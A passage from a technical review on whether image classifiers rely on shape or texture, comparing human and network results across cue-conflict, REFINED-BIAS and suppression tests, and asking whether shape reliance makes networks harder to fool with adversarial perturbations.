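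Conversely, a robust feature can be incomprehensible. Suppose each image carried one of two solid black-and-white QR codes, according to its class. A change of 8 levels would barely affect the codes, so a feature that told them apart would be robust. People could easily see the codes, and with practice might tell them apart, but they couldn't read what either one stands for.

None of this shows that people can recognise the non-robust features of real photographs. Stripes on a blank background are unusually easy to see, and visibility depends on the viewing conditions. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, pooled 18 sets of measurements and modelled how sensitivity varies with the fineness, size and colour of a pattern, the brightness of the background, and the distance from where the person is looking. Some patterns are too fine to see at any contrast. The National Research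 Council's *Emergent Techniques for Assessment of Visual Performance* (1985) puts the limit at about 60 cycles per degree. Detail in a photograph can also mask a faint pattern that would be easy to see on a grey background. To find out whether people can recognise what a classifier uses, researchers have to show them the pattern at a known size and brightness and record their answers.

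## Test images: do classifiers rely on shape or on texture?

Most such comparisons between people and networks test shape and texture. Researchers make images that keep one and remove or replace the other, then record how people and networks classify them. The changes are usually obvious and far exceed the size limit for adversarial perturbations, so the results concern which evidence a classifier uses, not whether that evidence is robust.

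Early results suggested that networks use shape much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape. The networks also accounted for human judgements of shape that earlier models had mostly failed to explain. From 2018 on, results with other test images suggested that networks do not use shape as people do.

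### Golf-ball teapots and glass animals

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface of a different object, for example giving a teapot the dimples of a golf ball. They tested VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, on these pictures. Its top-ranked class matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th out of 1,000 classes, although people in pilot tests named the shapes easily.

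With so few correct answers of either kind, this is weak evidence for a preference. When Baker and colleagues compared only the scores for the shape label and the texture label, texture scored higher for 23 pictures and shape for 17. Shape scored higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. One explanation they offer is that a sofa can come in any fabric, while a leopard's fur varies little between leopards and its outline changes with every pose.

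VGG-19's first choice was also wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It labelled a glass goose "web site". "Envelope" was its first or second answer for 14 of the outlines, probably because envelopes are also white with thin black lines. These failures are hard to interpret, because a network trained on photographs may do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture.

Baker and colleagues' last experiment largely avoids this problem because it started from silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later account of the work, one version scrambled the arrangement of the object's parts but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Another version altered the contour locally but kept the overall shape, and there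 people had no difficulty while the networks failed. A plain silhouette has no surface texture, so the local evidence must have been contour. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks use local shape but have no access to global shape.

### Classifying from small squares

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced networks that cannot use global shape. These networks, called BagNets, are modified versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN. A BagNet computes the evidence for each class separately in small overlapping squares, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and averages the results. A square's position in the picture does not affect the average, so five unconnected wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

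With 33-pixel squares, about a seventh of the picture's width, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, this fell to 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

Brendel and Bethge also published the squares that gave the most evidence for each class. These showed beaks for flamingos and printed letters for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. A person can recognise all of these, but few people would call a beak or a finger a texture.

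BagNets reach high accuracy on ImageNet using only local evidence. Ordinary networks differ in whether they do the same. Brendel and Bethge used the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues to scramble photographs while keeping their local statistics. The accuracy of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered several patches of a photograph, separately and then together. For VGG-16, the separate effects of patches more than 30 pixels apart nearly added up to their joint effect, as such effects must in a BagNet. In deeper networks, distant patches interacted more, which suggests that these networks combine evidence over larger areas.

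### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but recognised that this could be because such images were unlike those the networks were trained on. So they used style transfer to make pictures that contained evidence from both shape and texture and still looked something like photographs, such as the cat with an elephant's skin.

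Style transfer adjusts a picture's pixels so that a network's responses to it match the network's responses to two other images as closely as possible. In a deep layer, the responses should match those to the cat photograph at each position, which keeps the cat's layout. The sums $G_{ij}$, which ignore position, should match those for the elephant skin, which adds the skin's texture.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 test images, each combining one of 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with one of 48 texture pictures. Both sets were spread evenly over 16 categories, such as cat, clock and bottle, and all four networks in the study had classified all the originals correctly. The texture pictures for animals usually showed skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side.

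Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

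where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that name the shape's category and the texture's category. Suppose a network sees 100 cats with elephant skin and answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, in stark contrast to people. They acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. The score doesn't reflect this difficulty because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

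### Why networks give texture answers

A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images scored 81% for shape, so the architecture does not force a network to rely on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) looked for the cause in ordinary training. They first trained networks on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which suggested that something about ImageNet training causes the texture bias.

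Part of the cause is how photographs are cropped for that training. To add variety, researchers usually cut a random rectangle from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. Such a crop may show plenty of fur but only a fragment of the cat's outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%.

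Other random alterations of the training pictures (augmentations) had larger effects when combined. The table gives results for ResNet-50, with each row adding to the one above. Shape match is the share of all cue-conflict pictures for which the network's label matched the shape, and texture match is the share for which it matched the texture.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
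|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network classifies by shape more often than by texture, even though it was not trained on stylised images. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by more than five percentage points.

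The training objective mattered less. AlexNet's shape bias was 47.0% when it learned its features by predicting how far a photograph had been rotated, against 29.8% with ordinary labels. This was mostly because it gave fewer texture answers: texture match dropped from 41.2% to 24.3%, while shape match rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar responses to altered versions of the same photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0% in ResNet-50. Ordinary training with the same alterations produced 40.4%, which suggests that the alterations were responsible for SimCLR's result.

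Architecture also had a modest effect. Among 16 networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias, but texture answers were still the majority. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had a shape bias between 14.9% and 36.7%.

A network with a low shape bias can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape category of a cue-conflict picture from their internal responses. It was right 77.9% of the time using AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 66.2% using the corresponding point in ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The networks' final layers made little use of this information.

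### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Style transfer spreads the new texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether this matters by painting the background of Geirhos and colleagues' pictures white. The shape bias of an unchanged ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the object to half its size raised it to 87.7%, which fits their explanation that as an object gets smaller, its surface area shrinks faster than the length of its outline.

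In a separate experiment, they trained networks on simple coloured discs, outlines and patterns. The networks favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, with no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture. Photographs are much more complicated than these images, but the result with the white backgrounds is hard to dismiss. The same network scored 21% or 66% on nearly the same pictures, so the score depends heavily on how much of each kind of evidence they contain.

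Kim and colleagues have four further objections, the first of which is that cue-conflict pictures don't cleanly separate shape from texture. Across object classes, networks' success at naming the shape in these pictures correlated with their success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the "shape" is mainly local. Their success at naming the texture also correlated with their success on the shape tests, which suggests that the textures contain contours, as one would expect if the "bottle" texture is made up of many small bottles.

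The shape and the texture in a cue-conflict picture are also not equally easy to recognise. In a picture of a keyboard covered with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard is unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. People's 95.9% shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures that they couldn't recognise. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the original answer screen also raised the shape bias, because its icons were silhouettes.

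Another objection is that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second names each ten times as often. Hermann and colleagues had already reduced this problem by reporting the two match rates separately, but most comparisons between networks use only the ratio.

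The last objection is that the test limits which labels a network can choose. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third for a picture, but the test doesn't include rabbits, the network gets credit for "cat" even though its actual answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues tested a group of CNNs on cue-conflict pictures. With the restricted labels, average accuracy was 20% for shape and 30% for texture. When any ImageNet class could be the answer, these figures fell to 4% and 21%.

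### Shape and texture in separate pictures

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains evidence of only shape or only texture. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 pictures of each. To make a shape picture, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them.

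They then look at where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all its classes. If its rank for picture $i$ is $r_i$, the score over $N$ pictures is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A network that ranks the correct class first for one picture and fourth for another scores $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture. Dividing the shape score by the sum of the two gives a shape preference comparable to the old shape bias.

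People found these pictures much clearer. The 66 participants who saw them named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. Kim and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for cue-conflict pictures. Some of that difference may come from the task, since participants had to find two classes in each cue-conflict picture but only one in each new picture.

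On REFINED-BIAS, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so the network that seemed strongly biased towards texture uses shape and texture about equally well when it gets them separately. As a check, a BagNet with 9-pixel squares scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected for a network that can't combine distant parts of a picture.

One weakness of the test is that the shapes and textures come from different classes, so a network that was good at recognising hourglasses and bad at recognising strawberries would appear to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture. When they added less distinctive classes, four types of training meant to encourage the use of shape no longer had a significant effect on shape preference. They take this as a reason to avoid such classes, but it also leaves open whether their findings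 apply to the many ImageNet classes that have neither a very distinctive shape nor a very distinctive texture.

### Removing one kind of evidence at a time

Burgert and colleagues altered photographs to suppress one kind of visual information at a time. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths fine variation but largely preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

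Twenty people saw pictures from the same 16 categories as in the cue-conflict test, again for a fifth of a second, but chose from written names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any picture. The table shows how much accuracy people and networks kept, relative to the original photographs.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
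| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more from the finer shuffling than from the filter, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. With modern training, which uses more augmentation and runs for longer, the same architecture kept more than twice as much without local shape. ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN, kept slightly more still. MobileNetV3, a small network, did not benefit from modern training in the same way. The results also depend a little on scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the top answer regardless of its probability raised what the standard ResNet-50 kept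 without local shape from 28% to 36%.

Sixteen broad categories are an easy test, however. Fine surface detail is probably more important for telling one breed of dog from another than for telling a dog from a truck. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the filter and 24% after the finer shuffling. The filter reduced accuracy less than the shuffling did for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes least affected by shuffling, and people would also describe these largely by their surface.

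Other kinds of image gave different results. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on five collections of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. Removing colour caused the largest drop in performance in most of the medical collections, though not for chest images, which are already grey. Removing texture caused a large drop in all five satellite and aerial collections, and removing colour also lowered performance. This makes sense for classes such as farmland, which have no characteristic outline. A "texture bias" or "shape bias" therefore depends on both the network and its training images, and results from ImageNet are weak evidence about a network that classifies skin lesions.

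### Small contours or fine texture?

The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper directly contradicts Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion, but the two groups disagree partly because they define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count the wrinkles on an elephant-skinned cat as texture because their definition requires only uniform statistics. Under Burgert and colleagues' definition, a deep wrinkle could also count as local shape, and the bilateral filter would preserve it. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the cue-conflict results may reflect reliance on local shape.

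What Burgert and colleagues call local shape is largely what Brendel and Bethge called local features, which Geirhos and colleagues had cited as support for the texture hypothesis. The size of the shuffled squares shows this overlap. A 6 by 6 grid on a 224-pixel picture gives squares about 37 pixels wide. If a pattern can lie anywhere, it has a 61% chance of falling entirely within one square and surviving if it is 9 pixels wide, but less than a 2% chance if it is 33 pixels wide. The finer shuffling therefore leaves the grain of fur intact but cuts up nearly everything the size of the largest BagNet squares, including eyes and beaks. A BagNet with 33-pixel squares should do badly on such pictures too, even though it doesn't use the arrangement of its squares at all.

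The disagreement is partly substantive, because the filter tests something that the cue-conflict pictures don't. If the standard ResNet-50 depended mainly on the finest surface grain, smoothing that grain should have reduced its accuracy by more than a fifth. But a fairer comparison with shuffling would remove equal shares of texture and shape. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture in a picture and 80% of the shape, while the finer shuffling leaves only 18% of the shape. Gaussian blur removes more of the texture, leaving 35%, but it also removes a third of the shape.

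Shuffling also adds sharp edges along the cuts that were not in the photograph. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines along the cuts onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and the full shuffling reduced it to 7%. About half of the loss could therefore come from the lines, though they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with the shuffling, so most of its loss came from the rearrangement. Their measure of texture can't register the added edges, because any amount of fine detail at or above the original counts as 100%.

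The tests also measure different things. Cue-conflict pictures show whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree. REFINED-BIAS shows whether it can recognise objects from one of them alone, and suppression shows whether it can still recognise objects when one is suppressed. A network that could recognise every object perfectly from either shape or texture would score 1 for both on REFINED-BIAS and lose no accuracy when either was suppressed. Its shape bias could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on which it followed when they disagreed, so a network with a low shape bias can still be good at using shape.

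The same reasoning explains an apparent contradiction in the results for people. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, scrambling the parts of a silhouette cut people's accuracy to 28%, but in Burgert and colleagues' experiment they kept 97% when the squares of a 3 by 3 grid changed places. A square 75 pixels wide can hold a dog's whole face, which is enough to recognise the dog. A silhouette has no detail besides its outline, so people have nothing else to recognise it by when its parts are scrambled.

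The evidence is fairly consistent that CNNs with standard ImageNet training can use shape but depend more than people do on patterns a few dozen pixels wide or smaller. People can name many of these patterns, such as beaks, letters and fur.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from CNNs. A vision transformer instead divides the picture into patches and uses *attention*, a calculation that lets the result for each patch depend on every other patch from the first layer on. This might favour global shape. In a related test, Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods, and the shape bias hardly changed (20.2%, against 23.2% for the original).

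In Burgert and colleagues' test, ViT, a standard vision transformer, kept 64% of its accuracy without local shape and 92% without texture. The modern ResNet-50 kept 62% and 87%, so the two architectures perform similarly when both have modern training. Two later transformers, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71% without local shape. Modern networks may do better partly because they are often trained on pictures with pieces erased or pasted in from other pictures, which resemble shuffled squares.

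Kim and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of test. When any ImageNet class was allowed as an answer, six transformers and transformer-CNN hybrids had a shape bias of only about 20% to 35% on cue-conflict pictures, which would make them texture-biased. On REFINED-BIAS, all six scored higher for shape than for texture. The large version of CMT, a hybrid that combines convolution with attention, scored 0.89 for shape and 0.62 for texture, while the base version of ViT scored 0.72 and 0.64. Training again seems to matter at least as much as architecture, since a ResNet-50 trained on mixtures of pictures scored 0.85 for shape, well above ViT.

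Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best known, learned to match 400 million pictures to their captions. Of the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, CLIP came closest to people. It kept 76% of its accuracy without local shape, the same share as people, and 95% without texture. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on about two billion captioned pictures, by adding a simple ImageNet classifier on top of the frozen network. The cue-conflict test showed a significant preference for shape in one of three versions, and REFINED-BIAS showed it in all three.

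Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct a network towards the meaning of a picture and away from its surface detail. This is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more training data, because CLIP learned from about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures without captions, also favoured shape over texture in Kim and colleagues' tests. DeiT, which learned only from ImageNet, came within three percentage points of CLIP when local shape was missing.

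## Training comparisons: does more reliance on shape make a classifier harder to fool?

Standard CNNs depend more than people do on small local patterns, and tiny perturbations can fool them. Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, calls the bias towards texture "perhaps the main reason" why CNNs are vulnerable to them. If so, a network that relied on shape should be harder to fool.

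Some researchers have trained networks to resist attacks and then measured how much they rely on shape. Others have trained networks to rely on shape and then attacked them. The networks trained to resist attacks do rely more on shape, but training a network to rely on shape does little to protect it.

### From robustness to shape

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained 18-layer ResNets on three image collections: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels) and Caltech-256 (about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories). For each collection, they trained one standard model and nine robust models, which differed in the attack and budget used in training. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary pictures, and this alone might change how they handle unusual ones, so Zhang and Zhu added as a control an undertrained standard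 model with roughly the same ordinary accuracy as some of the robust models.

They then used style transfer to replace the textures in the test pictures while mostly keeping the shapes. The standard model and the control each still recognised 7% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures they had originally classified correctly, while the robust models recognised 15% to 21% of theirs. The gain over the standard model was smaller on Caltech-256, where the robust models recognised 20% to 23%, the standard model 17% and the control 10%.

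Another test pushed every colour value towards its minimum or maximum. A value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ nothing changes. At $p = 8$ a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at $p = 1024$ it becomes almost 1. Fur and fabric lose their fine gradations, while contours become sharper. On these altered pictures, the robust models lost less accuracy than the standard one, and the most robust lost the least. Shuffling squares of the picture reduced the robust models' accuracy more than the standard model's in most tests.

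A little adversarial training produced the whole gain on the stylised pictures, and making the model more robust did not add to it. The Caltech-256 model trained with a budget of 1 level recognised 22% of these pictures, and the one trained with a budget of 8 levels recognised 20%. Under a PGD attack of 8 levels, the first model's accuracy was 2% and the second's was 31%.

The kind of attack used in training also matters. When Zhang and Zhu trained a model against small spatial distortions instead of colour changes, it remained about as vulnerable to PGD as a standard model. By one measure, its maps of the most influential pixels also behaved like a standard model's. The shift towards shape therefore seems to come from learning to resist small colour changes, rather than from adversarial training in general.

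Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran a similar comparison on the full ImageNet. They trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 against a seven-step PGD attack with a whole-image budget of 3. This attack reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 0.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one to 36%. On ordinary photographs, the adversarially trained model was less accurate than the standard one (58% against 76%).

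On the cue-conflict pictures, shape bias rose from 26% in the standard network to 65% in the robust one for AlexNet, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50. The averages are about 25% for standard networks and 67% for robust ones. Because this score is a disputed ratio, it helps that Chen and colleagues also used pictures with little shape or little texture. They started from photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly, so both start at 100% accuracy. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

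| Altered photographs | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled squares | 58% | 34% |
| Stylised | 11% | 16% |
| Pure black and white | 17% | 54% |
| Silhouettes | 4% | 22% |
| Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 57% | 49% |

Neither the standard nor the robust version had trained on silhouettes, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the difference. The results on stylised pictures are weaker evidence, because the robust ResNet-50 scored only five percentage points higher than the standard one, and the robust GoogLeNet scored slightly lower than its standard version (12.5% against 13.7%). Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the robust models' advantage as consistent.

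The last row comes from ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 common kinds of image damage, or *corruptions*. The robust versions of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet did worse on it than the standard versions, and only AlexNet improved. A network that is better at resisting adversarial perturbations can therefore be worse at classifying images with common corruptions such as snow or blur.

### What changes inside a robust network

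One might expect a network that favours shape to contain more units that detect whole objects. Chen and colleagues found the reverse.

Chen and colleagues first compared the filters using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is low for a smooth filter. From the standard to the robust version of each network, the average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. When they added random noise to the pictures, the first-layer responses of the standard AlexNet became rougher, while those of the robust AlexNet hardly changed. Smooth filters average out differences between neighbouring pixels, so less of the noise reaches later layers.

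Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to find out what individual units detect. This method compares where a unit responds with regions that people have marked as showing one of about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "sky" or "striped", and labels the unit with the concept it matches best. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and raised the number of texture detectors by a third. The number of object detectors fell by a fifth and that of part detectors by a quarter. In AlexNet, the remaining object detectors also tended to detect simpler things. The network lost 30 dog units and 13 cat units, and gained 40 sky units and 12 ceiling units.

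Units in robust networks also responded to fewer kinds of input, about 22 concepts on average instead of 26. Chen and colleagues suggest that this leaves an attacker fewer inputs to exploit. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the counts and did not test it separately.

So a network that mostly chooses shape can have more "texture" units than one that mostly chooses texture. Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many of the network's correct shape and texture answers changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust networks consist mostly of generalists, simple units that help with both shape and texture.

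This makes sense if a network recognises an outline by combining many simple responses. In the robust AlexNet, units labelled "striped" responded most strongly to plain edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and grids and zebras in the fifth. An edge detector is as useful for recognising a bottle's outline as a zebra's stripes. Network Dissection has no category for single lines or silhouettes, so a unit that detects them may get a texture label instead. Chen and colleagues recommend adding those categories.

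They found the same internal shift in a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures, which had more colour and texture units and fewer object units than the standard network. This network is very easy to fool despite its strong shape bias. A shift to simpler units therefore can't be enough to make a network robust.

### Shape training and everyday damage

Zhang and Zhu ended by asking whether a network that captured global features better would be more robust even without adversarial training. One way to test this is stylised training, which gives each training photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the class and the network has to use other features.

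Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks with a higher shape bias were more robust to many image distortions absent from their training data. These distortions, such as noise, were not computed to fool a particular network, so the result does not show that relying on shape protects against attack, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of this.

Greater reliance on shape may not be what makes networks more robust, even to common image corruptions. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training on edge drawings produced a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs, and that stylised edge drawings produced a stronger one still. According to Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, one of the 2021 paper's methods raised shape bias without making networks more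 robust to corruptions. Stylisation may instead help because it exposes a network to a great variety of surface textures.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that the benefit of relying on shape depends on the type of corruption and on the object. They trained one ResNet-50 on a mixture of photographs and shape pictures, such as edge maps, and another on a mixture of photographs and pictures cut into squares and shuffled. Averaged over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the shape-trained network was more accurate (46% against 41%). But the texture-trained network did better on elastic distortion, which warps the picture, and on all four kinds of blur, which are corruptions that alter contours more than surfaces. On zoom blur, it scored 51% against 44%.

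They also trained separate networks on shape pictures alone and on texture pictures alone, using 64 classes of animals and 64 of manufactured objects. Shape gave higher accuracy for the objects (71% against 62%), while texture did better for the animals (74% against 69%). On corrupted pictures, shape's lead for objects grew (34% against 19%), and texture kept a small lead for animals (28% against 25%). So shape is not more reliable than texture for every class.

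### Attacking networks that learned from stylised pictures

Gavrikov and Keuper used 40-step PGD, with full access to each network, to attack the standard ResNet-50 and the network trained only on stylised pictures. The attack could change each pixel value by at most half a level out of 255, which is a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. The stylised-only network had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 21% for the standard network, but it kept only 12.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.4%.

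Part of that gap comes from the stylised-only network's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, 60% against the standard network's 76%. But it also lost a larger share of that accuracy under attack, keeping 20% of it while the standard network kept 24%. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures did slightly better than the standard network, with 22.5% accuracy under attack.

Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, had already found a similar result with an attack that could make much larger changes to the picture. They used a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both kinds of picture and then trained further on ordinary photographs. The attack was ten-step PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class. With changes limited to 6% of the picture's largest value, or about 15 levels for a bright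 picture, the accuracy of both this network and the standard one fell to 0%.

The stylised training did help under weaker attacks once Orhan and Lake added a memory. The memory stores the network's internal response to each of the 1.28 million training photographs and that photograph's label. To classify a new picture, the system compares the network's response to it with all the stored responses and gives more weight to the labels of the closest matches. The table shows accuracy for the two systems with memory.

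| What the attacker knows | Standard features | Features from stylised training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64% | 70% |
| Only a separately trained network | 55% | 63% |
| The network but not the stored memory | 17% | 34% |
| The network and the memory | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The better features doubled accuracy against an attacker who didn't know which pictures were stored in memory. That could matter in practice, since a company might publish its network and keep the stored pictures private. But an attacker who knew everything defeated both systems almost completely, so the better features hadn't removed the weaknesses.

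Orhan and Lake's network may also have had little shape bias left, because it finished its training on ordinary ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on stylised pictures returned to choosing texture 80% of the time after further training of this kind. The stylised-only network, whose shape bias was certainly high, is a better test, and it also failed.

### Classifying from edges

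A more direct way to make a network use shape is to give it only the edges. The argument for this is that small pixel changes can't hide a strong edge. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and an edge separates a region with a value of 60 from one with a value of 160. Raising the darker side by 8 and lowering the lighter side by 8 still leaves a difference of 84. But a faint edge with a difference of only 12 levels can disappear or even reverse.

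In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues built a system that converts each picture to an edge map and classifies the map. They assumed an attacker who knew both the edge detector and the classifier. Ordinary edge detectors use thresholds that block the gradient an attacker needs, so Sun and colleagues gave the attacker a smooth approximation of the thresholds. Without such an approximation, a defence can look strong merely because its gradients are hard to compute.

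On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack depended heavily on the edge detector. Under 40-step PGD with a budget of 25 levels, accuracy was 0.2% with a neural-network edge detector and 40% with Canny, a classic detector that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It rose to 77% when Sun and colleagues modified Canny to discard weak changes before tracing edges. All three versions classify from edges, which are about as close to pure shape as a computer can easily get, and the protection came from ignoring the faint edges that an attacker can alter.

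The table compares the edge system with adversarial training.

| Collection and budget | Training | No attack | 10-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 25 levels | Edges | 87% | 79% | 77% |
| | Adversarial | 87% | 75% | 73% |
| CelebA (faces), 8 levels | Edges | 95% | 84% | 83% |
| | Adversarial | 93% | 83% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Edges | 79% | 45% | 33% |
| | Adversarial | 77% | 46% | 44% |
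| ImageNet, 4 levels | Edges | 64% | 31% | 23% |
| | Adversarial | 55% | 30% | 30% |

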